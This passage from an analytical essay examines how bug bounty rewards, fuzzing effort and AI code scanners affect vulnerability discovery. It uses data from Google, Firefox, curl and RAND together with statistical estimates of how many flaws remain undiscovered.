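The result also suggests that a low rate of bug reports is a poor reason to stop searching, because many bugs may remain. Before July 2024, Google received one Tier 0 bug every three months through this bounty, but researchers found 20 in the following six months. Some of those flaws may have been in new code, but the low earlier rate probably had a lot to do with how little Google paid.

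There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. The Tier 0 result compares only six bugs in 18 months with 20 in six months, and the 95% confidence interval for its elasticity runs from 2.2 to 32.4. Google also launched a separate bounty for its cloud products in October 2024, which brought its own publicity. When Wang and colleagues leave out all cloud bugs, the rise in the total number disappears, but the rise in Tier 0 bugs and exceptionally good reports remains.

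The elasticities also don't isolate the effect of posted prices. In the bounties with unchanged rewards, the average payment rose by 76%. Payments depend on which bugs people report, so the average can rise if the reports get better, even when posted prices don't change. For the main bounty, the calculation therefore mixes the effect of Google's higher prices with that of the better reports those prices may have attracted.

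Wang and colleagues also lacked data on how many flaws Google's systems contained at any time, and on whether Google's own engineers would have found the same ones. Some researchers may have moved to Google from other companies' bounties, which could leave other software less well searched. Security as a whole may therefore have gained less than Google did.

### Who gets the money

Wang and colleagues found that the extra bugs came from returning researchers, who shifted towards the most serious flaws, and from a small group of very productive newcomers. The number of new researchers hardly changed after July 2024, and most newcomers never found a bug. Wang and colleagues suggest that many participants come across bugs during other work and don't respond much to prices, whereas professionals pursue higher rewards.

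Maillart and colleagues found a similarly uneven pattern on HackerOne. The share of researchers with more than x bounties in one programme fell as x^−1.63, so researchers with more than ten bounties were about 2% as common as those with more than one. The paper gives the upper limit as about 40 bounties in its text but 400 in a caption.

Money is spread more unevenly among researchers than bugs are, because a researcher's total reward rises faster than the number of bugs they find. If both curves held for everyone, the top 1% of researchers in a programme would get about half of the money, and the top 20% would get about 80%. The real split is probably less extreme because nobody exceeds the upper limit.

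This makes bug hunting a risky way for one person to earn a living. A researcher who searches for a year and finds nothing may have to stop, even if the search was a good bet. A company running hundreds of searches can absorb the failures and wait for a large reward. If rewards are very uneven, long searches will suit companies and governments better than individuals, even when everyone has the same chance of success per hour.

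Bounty totals are also modest by brokers' standards. Google paid about $17 million across all its bounties in 2025, according to ForkLog, which would buy two iPhone chains at Crowdfense's top price. Trend Micro estimates that brokers pay 20 to 40 times as much as its contest does for a full phone chain, but only two to five times as much for a home router exploit. The gap is widest for the few exploits that governments want most, so most people who find a flaw couldn't sell it for anything near the top broker prices.

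### Higher rewards since 2025

Several companies have raised their top rewards since the Google study. In October 2025, Apple doubled its maximum to $2 million for a zero-click chain and said it wanted to reward complete chains over individual exploits. Schneier (2025) reports in *Apple's Bug Bounty Program* that bonuses can more than double that sum.

Apple also raised its maximum reward for a one-click chain from $250,000 to $1 million. The maximum for a zero-click chain was four times as high and is now only twice as high, but the difference in dollars grew from $750,000 to $1 million. Whether Apple's rewards became steeper therefore depends on whether one compares ratios or differences.

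OpenAI has raised its bug bounty rewards twice. It first increased its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. The second increase came in November 2026, weeks after Google had paused part of its open-source bounty. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of OpenAI's ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. The base reward for an exceptional critical flaw stayed at up to $100,000, although new bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. Base rewards therefore rise less steeply with severity than before, because the increases went mainly to flaws below the top level.

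Of the new bonuses, OpenAI's loyalty programme may come closest to paying more for each further flaw. It has five tiers, and researchers in higher tiers get larger bonuses. The Zero Day Initiative has a similar system. ForkLog reports that its researchers earn one point for every dollar they receive during a calendar year, and that more points bring a higher status and a corresponding bonus. If a researcher who had earned $50,000 in a year got 20% extra on later rewards, a flaw that used to earn $5,000 would earn $6,000.

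This reward is convex in the number of flaws one person reports. But the extra $1,000 depends on the finder's record, and fixing the flaw protects users no more than it would if a newcomer had reported it for $5,000. Companies probably offer such bonuses to keep good researchers from moving to other bounties. Maillart and colleagues found that many researchers do move.

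## How quickly does the search for flaws run dry?

Bounty records show how much a further flaw earns but not how much effort it takes to find. That effort is easiest to measure in fuzzing, because a fuzzer repeats one simple step and a computer can count the repetitions. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured how much more machine time each further discovery takes.

### What more machines buy

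Böhme and Falk ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. LibFuzzer tested 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz four times each, for six hours at a time. It also tested another 25 programs, each containing one known vulnerability, 20 times each. AFL tested six more programs for four days at a time, and one of them, the XML library libxml2, for 90 days.

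One study found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same flaws. One machine took 5 hours and 40 minutes to find what LibFuzzer could find in 25 programs, and 512 machines would take less than a minute.

Each additional flaw found in the same amount of time multiplies the number of machines needed. If one machine finds a certain number of flaws in a day, finding one more that day might take two machines, two more might take four, and three more eight. In eight-minute tests of the 25 programs, going from one machine to 32 added only about four flaws.

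Böhme and Falk simulated 512 machines by recording when one machine made each discovery and dividing those times by 512. This assumes that every machine instantly learns what the others have found, so real searches should require more computing. In a small trial, 32 fuzzers that didn't share their discoveries did little better than 32 simpler ones that learn nothing from their own results.

The experiments also provide less evidence about a single program than the two laws suggest. Each of the 25 programs had only one flaw to find, and LibFuzzer stopped at the first crash in any program, so nobody recorded a second flaw in the same program. The flaw counts therefore describe a search across many programs. The evidence for a deeper search of one program is coverage, the amount of code the fuzzer has run, which followed the same pattern closely in most of the programs tested with LibFuzzer.

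The pattern was less regular with AFL. On Wireshark, which records network traffic, 64 machines would have covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight. On libxml2, coverage suddenly began to grow faster, which is why Böhme and Falk let that test run for three months. So a fuzzer that has slowed down may speed up again, perhaps because it has reached a new part of the program.

### Why each flaw costs more than the last

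Böhme and Falk explain the pattern with an urn of coloured balls. Each input the fuzzer tries is a ball drawn from the urn and put back, and each flaw is a colour. Common colours turn up early, and after that most draws repeat colours already drawn.

If each try has a chance p_i of finding flaw i, the average number of flaws found in n tries is the sum of 1 − (1 − p_i)^n over all the flaws. Suppose the first flaw turns up once in a million tries, the second once in two million, the third once in four million, and so on without end. The table shows the chance of having found each of the first four flaws, and the average number found among all of them.

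| Inputs tried | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 8 million | Flaws found on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 63% | 39% | 22% | 12% | 1.5 |
| 2 million | 86% | 63% | 39% | 22% | 2.4 |
| 4 million | 98% | 86% | 63% | 39% | 3.3 |
| 8 million | 99.97% | 98% | 86% | 63% | 4.3 |

Doubling the number of tries moves every percentage one column to the right, so the fuzzer gains about one flaw per doubling. With four flaws at each level of rarity, it would gain about four. In one of Böhme and Falk's simulations, with 1,000 flaws spread over 32 levels, the fuzzer found about 31 more flaws per doubling.

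The law depends on flaws differing this much in rarity. Böhme and Falk note that it doesn't hold if all flaws are equally easy to find. The law also applies only to one tool at a time. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners for comments, Cornelius Aschermann replied that how hard a bug is to find isn't fixed, and that a better fuzzer can make it orders of magnitude easier.

### What a doubling of effort adds to safety

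The earlier safety formula can now include search effort. Take the program with 20 flaws and an attacker who has a 20% chance of finding each. Suppose the defender starts with one machine-day of searching and closes one more flaw each time the total effort doubles.

| Total effort (machine-days) | Flaws left | Chance of staying safe | Gain from the next doubling (points) | Gain per extra machine-day (points) |
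|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.2% | 0.3 | 0.29 |
| 32 | 15 | 3.5% | 0.9 | 0.027 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 10.7% | 2.7 | 0.0026 |
| 32,768 | 5 | 32.8% | 8.2 | 0.00025 |
| 524,288 | 1 | 80% | 20 | 0.00004 |

Closing the last flaw is worth about 70 times as much as closing the first, but takes 524,288 times as much effort. The reward for each additional unit of effort therefore falls steeply, even though each flaw closed adds more than the one before.

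More generally, if each doubling of effort closes m flaws, it multiplies the chance of staying safe by (1/(1 − p))^m. In the table this factor is 1/0.8, or 1.25, so doubling effort raises the chance of staying safe by only 25%. The reward is convex in effort only if each doubling more than doubles that chance. If each doubling closes one flaw, p must be above 0.5. If p is 0.2, each doubling must close at least four flaws, since closing three multiplies the chance by 1.25³, or 1.95, and closing four multiplies it by 2.44.

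Several ordinary attackers can together push p above 0.5. If four attackers each have an independent 20% chance of finding a given flaw, there is a 59% chance that at least one of them will. So for a browser with many attackers, the reward could be convex in effort even though each flaw takes twice as much effort to find as the last.

This assumes that attackers find the last flaw as easily as the first. If they use tools like the defender's, the flaws that are hard for the defender to find are also hard for them. Suppose an attacker runs the same fuzzer as the defender, starting from scratch and with equal effort. Together they find what the defender would find by doubling the search, so by the law the attacker finds, on average, one flaw that the defender missed.

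| Defender's effort compared with the attacker's | Flaws that only the attacker finds, on average |
|---|---|
| One-tenth | 3.5 |
| Equal | 1 |
| Twice | 0.58 |
| 10 times | 0.14 |
| 100 times | 0.014 |

On these assumptions, each additional unit of effort brings a smaller reward than the last, unless the defender searches far less than the attacker. Raising the defender's effort from one-tenth of the attacker's to the same level removes about 2.5 of the flaws the attacker finds. A further increase, slightly larger than the first, removes only 0.4 more. Several attackers using this fuzzer are equivalent to one with their combined effort, so having several doesn't make the last flaw easier to find.

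Böhme and Falk give their own example of such a race, but one of its numbers looks wrong. In the example, Google increases its fuzzing from 25,000 machines to 2.5 million, finds five new critical bugs and fixes them. They write that an attacker with five million machines would then have at most about a 15% chance of finding another. A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, so Google found about 0.75 bugs per doubling. The attacker's search at least doubles the total amount of fuzzing, so it should find at least 0.75 more bugs on average. The 15% figure would be right if Google had found one bug instead of five.

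### Firefox since April 2026

A new tool, such as AI models that read code, can sharply increase the number of flaws found. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a Mozilla chart of the security bugs fixed in Firefox each month, from every source and at every level of severity. In 2025 the monthly figure stayed between 17 and 31. In April 2026 it was 423, more than in all of 2025.

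Those 423 bugs include the 271 that engineers found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). People and fuzzers had searched Firefox for two decades, and many flaws remained even though their monthly finds had levelled off at about 20. Willison mentions that one of the bugs was 20 years old and another 15.

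It is harder to tell what has happened since, because Mozilla has changed both its release schedule and its way of counting.

| Period | Count | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, average month | 21.5 | Bugs fixed |
| January 2026 | 25 | Bugs fixed |
| February 2026 | 61 | Bugs fixed |
| March 2026 | 76 | Bugs fixed |
| April 2026 | 423 | Bugs fixed |
| Release at the end of September 2026 | 76 | Vulnerabilities listed for the release |
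| Firefox 159, October 27, 2026 | 167 | CVEs, the entries in the public catalogue of flaws |

The September figure is from a Russian news report, Antipov's *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (2026). The October figure is from *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026), by the Japanese news site Security NEXT, which also reports that Mozilla rated 108 of the 167 high severity and none critical.

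Mozilla used to group many of the bugs its own staff found under a single CVE, as it did for Firefox 155 (Mozilla, 2026). By Firefox 158, released on October 13, it was giving each such bug its own CVE, according to *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (Mozilla, 2026). Some of the rise from 76 to 167 may therefore come from the change in counting. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warn in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that CVE counts alone are an unreliable measure, partly because software makers don't have to assign CVEs to flaws they find themselves.

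The October count can still be compared with 2025, since both count individual bugs. The 167 fixes in one release are about eight times what Firefox used to get in a month. Mozilla now puts out a main release every two weeks, so if every release had that many fixes, the monthly total would be about 360, not far below April's. One release isn't enough to establish a rate, but the number of finds clearly hasn't fallen back to 20 a month.

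That doesn't contradict Böhme and Falk's law. If each doubling of effort brings the same number of flaws, and effort doubles every few months, flaws will turn up at a steady pace. Mozilla kept using newer models after April, and others joined the search. At least six of the high-severity flaws fixed in Firefox 158 came from Amy Burnett, a researcher at OpenAI. To tell whether Firefox's flaws are running out, one would need to know how many were found per unit of searching, but Mozilla's counts don't include the amount of searching.

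### Empty scans of curl

curl is a much smaller program than Firefox. It transfers data over the internet, and its code runs in an estimated 30 billion installations. In May 2026, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received the results of a scan of its 178,000 lines of code with Mythos Preview. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg writes that curl's security team spent some hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that the documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also turned up about twenty other bugs that weren't vulnerabilities.

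Stenberg and his colleagues had expected a much longer list, but other tools had already searched curl's code. Over the previous eight to ten months, AI systems from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes. Stenberg noted that the earlier tools had more bugs to find, and easier ones, and that finding new ones was slowly getting harder. Böhme and Falk's law predicts this growing difficulty.

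By August 24, the scans had apparently stopped finding flaws. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) quotes Stenberg as writing on Mastodon that Mythos could find nothing more and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Fort works for AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding flaws. AISLE then ran its system on curl, sent in 29 reports, and says that six of them became CVEs within days.

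AISLE has an interest in this story, but curl's own pages support the main part of it. All six CVE numbers are among the ten that Stenberg (2026), in *[SECURITY ADVISORIES] curl 8.22.0*, announced on September 2. They include a use-after-free and a way to bypass a check on a server's identity. Curl's vulnerability record lists Fort as the finder of one of them, a flaw that could send a site's cookies to unrelated sites, and dates it to version 7.46.0, released in December 2015. The flaw was therefore in the code during all the empty scans.

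Fort presents the result as six to zero against Anthropic and OpenAI. This is unfair to them because curl's developers had already fixed the flaws those companies' tools had found, so the comparison covered only the flaws that were left. AISLE had also searched curl before, and its website lists another six curl CVEs from June. Those earlier searches missed at least one of the six flaws it found in August, since the cookie flaw was not new.

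Three weeks after the empty scans, on September 15, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a far more serious flaw, which the company's new scanner for open-source software had found. It was a use-after-free in the way curl uploads data over HTTP/2, a common web protocol. A malicious server could use it to run its own code on the uploading machine, although Stenberg explains on daniel.haxx.se that this requires so many conditions that a crash is much more likely. He rated it high severity, a rating curl had given to only two other flaws since 2021. A serious flaw had therefore remained, even though all six of the flaws AISLE found were rated low.

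Chauvin guessed in the spring that no later model would find as many old flaws as Mythos Preview, mainly because nobody had looked at most code before. Later searches have already found more flaws in curl than Mythos Preview did, but people had already been looking at curl's code.

### Stenberg's two tests

Daniel Stenberg's *Approaching zero bugs?* (daniel.haxx.se, April 2026) proposed two ways to tell whether a program is running out of flaws. The first is the age of the flaws people find, since only recent mistakes should remain once tools have found nearly all the old ones. The second is the rate of bug fixes, which should fall quickly once most bugs are gone. Stenberg concluded "We are not close" after seeing no fall in either measure for curl.

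He publishes figures with every release. Those in daniel.haxx.se's *Release presentation* for January, March and June 2026 let readers follow the second test through the year.

| Release | Vulnerabilities | Bug fixes | Days since the last release | Fixes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 6 | 391 | 63 | 6.2 |
| March | 4 | 264 | 63 | 4.2 |
| April | 8 | 282 | 49 | 5.8 |
| June | 18 | about 270 | 56 | 4.8 |
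| September | 10 | 302 | 70 | 4.3 |
| October | 22 | – | 42 | – |

In the autumn, curl's developers made a little over 200 fixes in just over three weeks, or about nine a day, so the low September figures were not the start of a decline. Those figures were low partly because the developers took the whole of July off from vulnerability reports to recover from the workload (Stenberg, 2026). A project's fix rate depends on how many people are searching and how much time its developers have, as well as on how many bugs are left.

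The number of vulnerabilities has risen more clearly. In April, Stenberg thought curl might publish close to 50 in 2026, but by November he had counted 81 confirmed ones. As of mid-2025, the highest yearly total he knew of was 24, in 2016.

The age test is less sensitive to how hard people are searching. If a team finds a quarter of the current flaws each month, as in the earlier example, the average flaw lasts about four months. daniel.haxx.se's *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025) put the average age of curl's vulnerabilities when found at about eight years. The median had recently fallen from seven years to six, but Stenberg wasn't sure whether that meant anything. AISLE's cookie flaw was more than ten years old, so the old flaws had not run out by August 2026.

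These ages also give a rough estimate of how many flaws were hidden in curl at any time. By the end of 2025, the curl project had published 170 vulnerabilities in just under 28 years. If each lasted eight years on average, the code typically contained about 50 of them that nobody had noticed. In December 2025, someone using this estimate might have expected to find about 50 more. People confirmed 81 in the next eleven months, and at the end of October Stenberg still saw no end to the reports.

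The estimate was too low because it counted only flaws that somebody eventually found, and until recently people had to search without good AI tools. A memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81 flaws in curl. Most of the other 67 were probably of kinds that don't crash the program, so the developers' years of fuzzing would have missed them.

### What finding nothing proves

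A searcher can also use the results of a single search to estimate what is left. While breaking German codes during the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out how to estimate the chance that the next observation will be something new. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of things seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations.

Suppose a fuzzer tries ten million inputs and triggers 12 different flaws, three of them only once. The chance that the next input will trigger a new flaw is about three in ten million, so another ten million inputs should reveal up to about three more. If each of the 12 flaws had turned up dozens of times, there would be little reason to expect the same fuzzer to find a thirteenth.

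The same method works for reports from people. If a project has received 40 valid reports and 30 of them describe flaws that nobody else reported, there is about a 75% chance that the next valid report will be new. If only four of the 40 do, the chance is about 10%. A project that discards duplicates without counting them loses its best evidence of how many flaws are left to find.

A related formula, from the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the minimum number of flaws not yet found. It squares the number found exactly once and divides by double the number found exactly twice. If the fuzzer found three flaws once and two flaws twice, the estimate is 9/4, so there are probably at least two more.

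These methods don't help if the search has found nothing. The Good–Turing estimate is then zero, because no flaw has turned up exactly once, and zero is far too optimistic after a short search. Statisticians instead use the rule of three. If n independent tries have found nothing, one can be 95% confident that the chance of success per try is no more than about 3/n. This is because, if the chance is p, all n tries fail with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. With any higher chance, n failures in a row would be less than 5% likely.

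For a handful of tries the rule is inexact, so the next table uses the full formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Scans that found nothing | Highest plausible chance that the next scan finds a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

A single empty scan therefore proves almost nothing, even about the next scan with the same tool. Stenberg wrote in May that he wanted curl scanned "over and over until they truly stop finding new problems." By this measure, that could take about a hundred scans. The scans would also have to be independent, but a model given the same instructions each time may keep reading the same parts of the code in the same way.

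The rule also applies to a team that stops fuzzing after 48 hours without a new crash. The team can be 95% sure only that new crashes come no more often than three every 48 hours. An attacker who ran the same fuzzer for a week could still find ten. To lower the upper bound on his expected finds to 0.03, the team would need 100 times as many crash-free hours as he will spend searching. For a week-long attack, that would take nearly two years, or a week with 100 times as many machines. A bounded audit could use this as a stopping rule if the defender can guess how much effort an attacker will make.

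Even a hundred empty scans provide no evidence about flaws that the tool can't find. In August, two systems had no more flaws to report in curl, and Fort lists a third, ZeroPath's, as also having come up empty. A fourth system then found six within days. After the first few empty scans, a defender will probably learn more by switching tools than by running the same one again.

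## Do attackers and defenders find the same flaws?

A fourth AI system found flaws in curl that three others had missed. This made curl's users safer only if an attacker might have found those flaws too, because a flaw that no attacker would ever find does no harm. Rescorla was among the first to use data to ask whether looking for vulnerabilities is worthwhile, and argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* that the long-run benefit was small.

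### Ten easy flaws and ten hard ones

The earlier safety calculation assumed a program with 20 flaws and an attacker with a 20% chance of finding each. Suppose instead that he has a 20% chance of finding each of ten flaws and a 1% chance of finding each of the other ten. The chance that he misses all 20 is then 0.8^10 × 0.99^10, or 9.7%.

| Flaws the defender closes | Chance that the system stays safe |
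|---|---|
| None | 9.7% |
| The ten that are hard for the attacker | 10.7% |
| Five of each kind | 31.2% |
| The ten that are easy for the attacker | 90.4% |
| All 20 | 100% |

Closing ten flaws can therefore add one percentage point or 81, depending on whether the defender finds the same ones as the attacker.

If the defender finds the attacker's easy flaws first, fixing the last flaws adds little. Closing the tenth easy flaw adds 18 points, but closing a hard one after that adds only 0.9. The last fix adds one point, compared with 20 when all the flaws were equally easy. The reward stops being convex halfway through the search, and a bounded audit that finds the ten easy flaws gets most of the benefit.

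The hard flaws become worth finding when many attackers search independently. With the ten easy flaws fixed, one attacker has about a 10% chance of getting in. The system stays safe 37% of the time against ten such attackers, and almost never against 100. But if the attackers use the same methods, so that their searches all succeed or fail together, 100 attackers are no more dangerous than one.

### A private stock of exploits

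The overlap between the flaws attackers and defenders find is hard to measure because attackers keep theirs secret. Ablon and Bogart (2017), of the American research organisation RAND, had unusual access to one secret collection for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. They studied 207 exploits from a private group whose researchers found most of the flaws themselves between 2002 and 2016.

By March 2016, outsiders had found and disclosed the flaws behind 75 of the exploits, or 36%. Ablon and Bogart's total of about 40% also includes eight flaws that the group disclosed itself.

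To estimate a yearly rate, they assumed that the owner of such a stock checks it once a year and throws out everything that has become public. The median loss was 5.76% of the stock with a yearly check and 0.87% with a check every 90 days.

They also estimate that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before somebody else discloses its flaw, and that half are gone after 5.07 years. A stock that shrinks by half in that time loses about 13% a year, more than twice the 5.76% figure. The difference is probably partly because 5.76% is the loss in a median year, which doesn't reflect the worst years. The survival estimate also covers only 127 exploits and leaves out some that were unlikely ever to become public, such as those for software that its maker had abandoned. The often-quoted figure of about 6% a year may therefore be too low for software that people still maintain.

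Even if others found 13% of the same flaws each year, skilled attackers could still have half their exploits after five years. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups look for different flaws than public researchers do and use different methods. They add that a small overlap could mean either that flaws are plentiful or that they are very hard to find. In both cases, a single fix adds little protection. If flaws are plentiful, an attacker has many others to use, and if they are very hard to find, the attacker would probably have missed the one the defender fixed.

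No trait of a flaw clearly predicted how long it would stay secret, so defenders can't use these results to decide which flaws to look for first. The study covered so few exploits, though, that it could easily have missed such a trait. Developers had removed 21 of the flaws by accident while revising their code, without anyone reporting a security problem. Exploit makers told Ablon and Bogart that they lost more exploits to code changes than to other people's discoveries. Rewriting old code may therefore be a useful defence even when nobody knows what is wrong with it.

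### Duplicate reports

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead used public records to count how often two parties reported the same flaw to a software maker. They looked mainly at flaws of high or critical severity.

| Software | Flaws | Flaws with a duplicate report | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
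| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Most of the duplicates arrived quickly, so the difference from the RAND figures is larger than it looks. Within three months of the first report, a second party had reported 9.5% of Chrome's flaws and 20.2% of Android's. RAND's figure for 90 days was 0.87%.

The two studies cover different flaws and different people. RAND compared one expert group's exploits, about 60% of them for closed-source software, with every flaw that became public. Herr and colleagues counted matches between any two people who reported flaws in open-source programs, whatever their skill, and between outsiders and Google's own fuzzing system. People who report flaws for credit or a bounty probably use similar tools on similar code, so they should find the same flaws more often than a bounty hunter and a spy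 would.

Different people may also be less likely to find the same flaw when it is severe. The bug bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of flaws in the most severe of its five tiers had duplicates, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two tiers. Defenders may therefore be least likely to have already found the flaws that attackers most want.

The duplicate counts have errors in both directions. People have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out, so later rediscoveries rarely appear in the records, which probably explains some of the clustering in the first month. Record-keeping is also poor. Two parties found Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. But the counts also include some finds that aren't independent, because researchers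 look where they see others having success.

A defender deciding whether to search needs to know what share of its own discoveries an attacker would also have made. Both studies measured something slightly different. RAND, for instance, measured the share of a private group's flaws that others found. Suppose attackers know 200 flaws in a program, defenders fix 2,000, and 20 are on both lists. The defenders have then removed 10% of the flaws attackers knew, but only 1% of their fixes removed a flaw that attackers knew. The other 99% helped only if someone would have found those flaws later.

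### Why a small attacker still finds something new

A large company can search far more than any single attacker, yet outsiders keep finding flaws it missed. One reason may be that some flaws are much harder to find than others. When researchers fuzzed several Linux programs, a few bugs caused a large share of the crashes, while most bugs turned up only a few times.

A power law describes this kind of pattern. Suppose flaws are ranked from easiest to hardest to find, and the chance of hitting one on any single try falls with the square of its rank. The second flaw is then a quarter as likely to turn up as the first, and the tenth is a hundredth as likely. The number of flaws a search finds grows roughly with the square root of the effort. The table compares an attacker whose search finds 20 flaws with defenders who search the same program for longer.

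| Defender's effort compared with the attacker's | Flaws the defender finds | Flaws that only the attacker finds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20 | 8 |
| 10 times | 64 | 3 |
| 30 times | 112 | 2 |
| 100 times | 205 | 1 |

Even a defender who puts in 100 times the attacker's effort misses, on average, one of the 20 flaws the attacker finds. To halve the number of missed flaws, the defender must search about four times as much. In the earlier race between two fuzzers, where each doubling of effort found one more flaw, a defender with the same hundredfold lead missed only 0.014 of the flaws the attacker found, as an average count. A defender's chance of finding everything an attacker finds therefore depends heavily on how many rare flaws there are.

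An attacker can find flaws the defender missed because luck decides which rare flaw turns up next. The easiest flaw is four times as likely to turn up as the second-easiest, so both sides will almost certainly find it early. But the hundredth is only 2% more likely than the hundred-and-first, so two searchers who get that far will often find different flaws. In simulations using crash data from ffmpeg, a video tool, an attacker still found about two flaws missed by a company with 30 times as many fuzzing runs. These few flaws can still be serious, since the hard-to-find bugs in the Linux programs studied seemed about as exploitable as the easy ones.

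### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

Researchers can also use the overlap between two searches to estimate how many flaws remain. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. Aggarwal and Singh's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* gives the example of someone who catches 41 frogs in a pond, marks them and releases them. A week later the person catches 62 frogs, six of them marked, so the estimated population is 41 × 62 / 6, or about 424. Aggarwal and Singh, who work for the bounty platform HackerOne, credit the security researcher Dan Geer with applying the method to software.

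Suppose two teams search the same program separately. One finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The team with 30 found 12 of the other's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, there must be 100 in total:

40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so about 42 of an estimated 100 remain. An attacker as good as the weaker team would find about 30% of those, or 13 flaws. This estimate is a much better reason to keep searching than the possibility that something remains.

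With only 12 matches, chance has a large effect on the estimate, and the true total could plausibly be from about 65 to 130. The bigger problem is that both teams may miss the same flaws. If both use fuzzers and the program has another 50 flaws that never cause a crash, neither team finds those flaws, and the estimate is still 100 when the true total is 150.

The estimate is also too low if some flaws are merely hard for both teams to find. Suppose a program has 50 easy flaws and 200 hard ones, and each team has a 60% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 5% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each team finds 40 flaws, and 18.5 of these are found by both. The formula then gives a total of about 86 flaws, when there are 250. The teams would think about 25 flaws remained unfound, but the true number would be nearly 190.

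Aggarwal and Singh also describe a way to estimate the total number of flaws from two searches in a row, where somebody fixes the flaws from the first before the second begins. If both searches take the same effort and find n₁ and n₂ flaws, the original total was about n₁² / (n₁ − n₂). In their example, two human teams find 80 flaws and then 60, which gives 320. They then imagine an AI system that finds 800 and then 720, which gives 8,000. These invented numbers illustrate why a low estimate shouldn't reassure anyone. The estimate covers only the flaws that one kind of searcher can find, and an attacker may be a different kind.

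A defender can reduce this bias by choosing teams with different methods, for example one that fuzzes and one that reads code. But if each method finds flaws that the other can't, the lists will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high. An overestimate is probably safer than an underestimate when deciding whether to stop searching.

### When both sides use the same AI model

In 2017, Ablon and Bogart noted that if researchers all used the same techniques, they could find many of the same flaws, even deeply buried ones. Chauvin expects shared AI models to have this effect.

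Suppose both sides run the same model on a program, and each run has an independent chance q of finding a particular flaw. If the defender runs the model k times and fixes what it finds, the chance that one run by the attacker finds a flaw that the defender missed is

q × (1 − q)^k.

The chance that one run by the attacker finds a given flaw the defender missed can't be large. The defender will almost certainly have found an easy flaw, and the attacker will probably miss a hard one too. The chance is at most 25% if the defender has done one run, 3.5% after ten runs and 0.37% after 100. In a program with 100 flaws, a single run by the attacker after the defender's 100 would therefore find at most 0.37 new flaws on average, however easy or hard the flaws are.

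A defender who runs the model much more often than attackers do can therefore stop worrying about most of the flaws attackers will find with it. But an attacker who also runs it 100 times raises the limit back to 25% per flaw. The calculation doesn't cover attackers with a different model or better instructions, and it doesn't help a company that never runs the model. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that many companies invest too little in defence to benefit from such advances.

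There is little public evidence on how often different models find the same flaws. Aggarwal and Singh report that Anthropic tested two of its models on about 1,000 open-source projects. Claude Opus 4.6 caused about 275 crashes in the two least severe categories, and the later Mythos Preview caused 595. Even if Mythos Preview reproduced all of Opus's crashes, more than half of its own were new. These totals don't show whether Opus found anything that Mythos Preview missed, which a defender would need to know before dropping the older model.

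Repeated runs of one model can also give different results. When Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try to exploit known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, so two people who each made a few attempts would rarely have ended up with the same exploit. That test measured exploitation rather than discovery, but if discovery is similarly random for hard flaws, a defender has to run a model many times to find most of what an attacker could find with it.

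Defenders may also get the best models first, because companies can restrict access to closed models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, but in October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model performed only as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 160, just below GPT-5.5 from April at 162, while the best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

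The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reached a similar estimate with different tests that summer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare.

How much they can do in that time depends on how hard the flaws are to find. If a search finds a quarter of the remaining flaws each month, 18% will be left after six months. If it finds only 1% a month, 94% will be left, although an open-weight model that has just caught up would also be slow to find them. The lag doesn't protect against attackers who can already use the best closed models, which might include governments.

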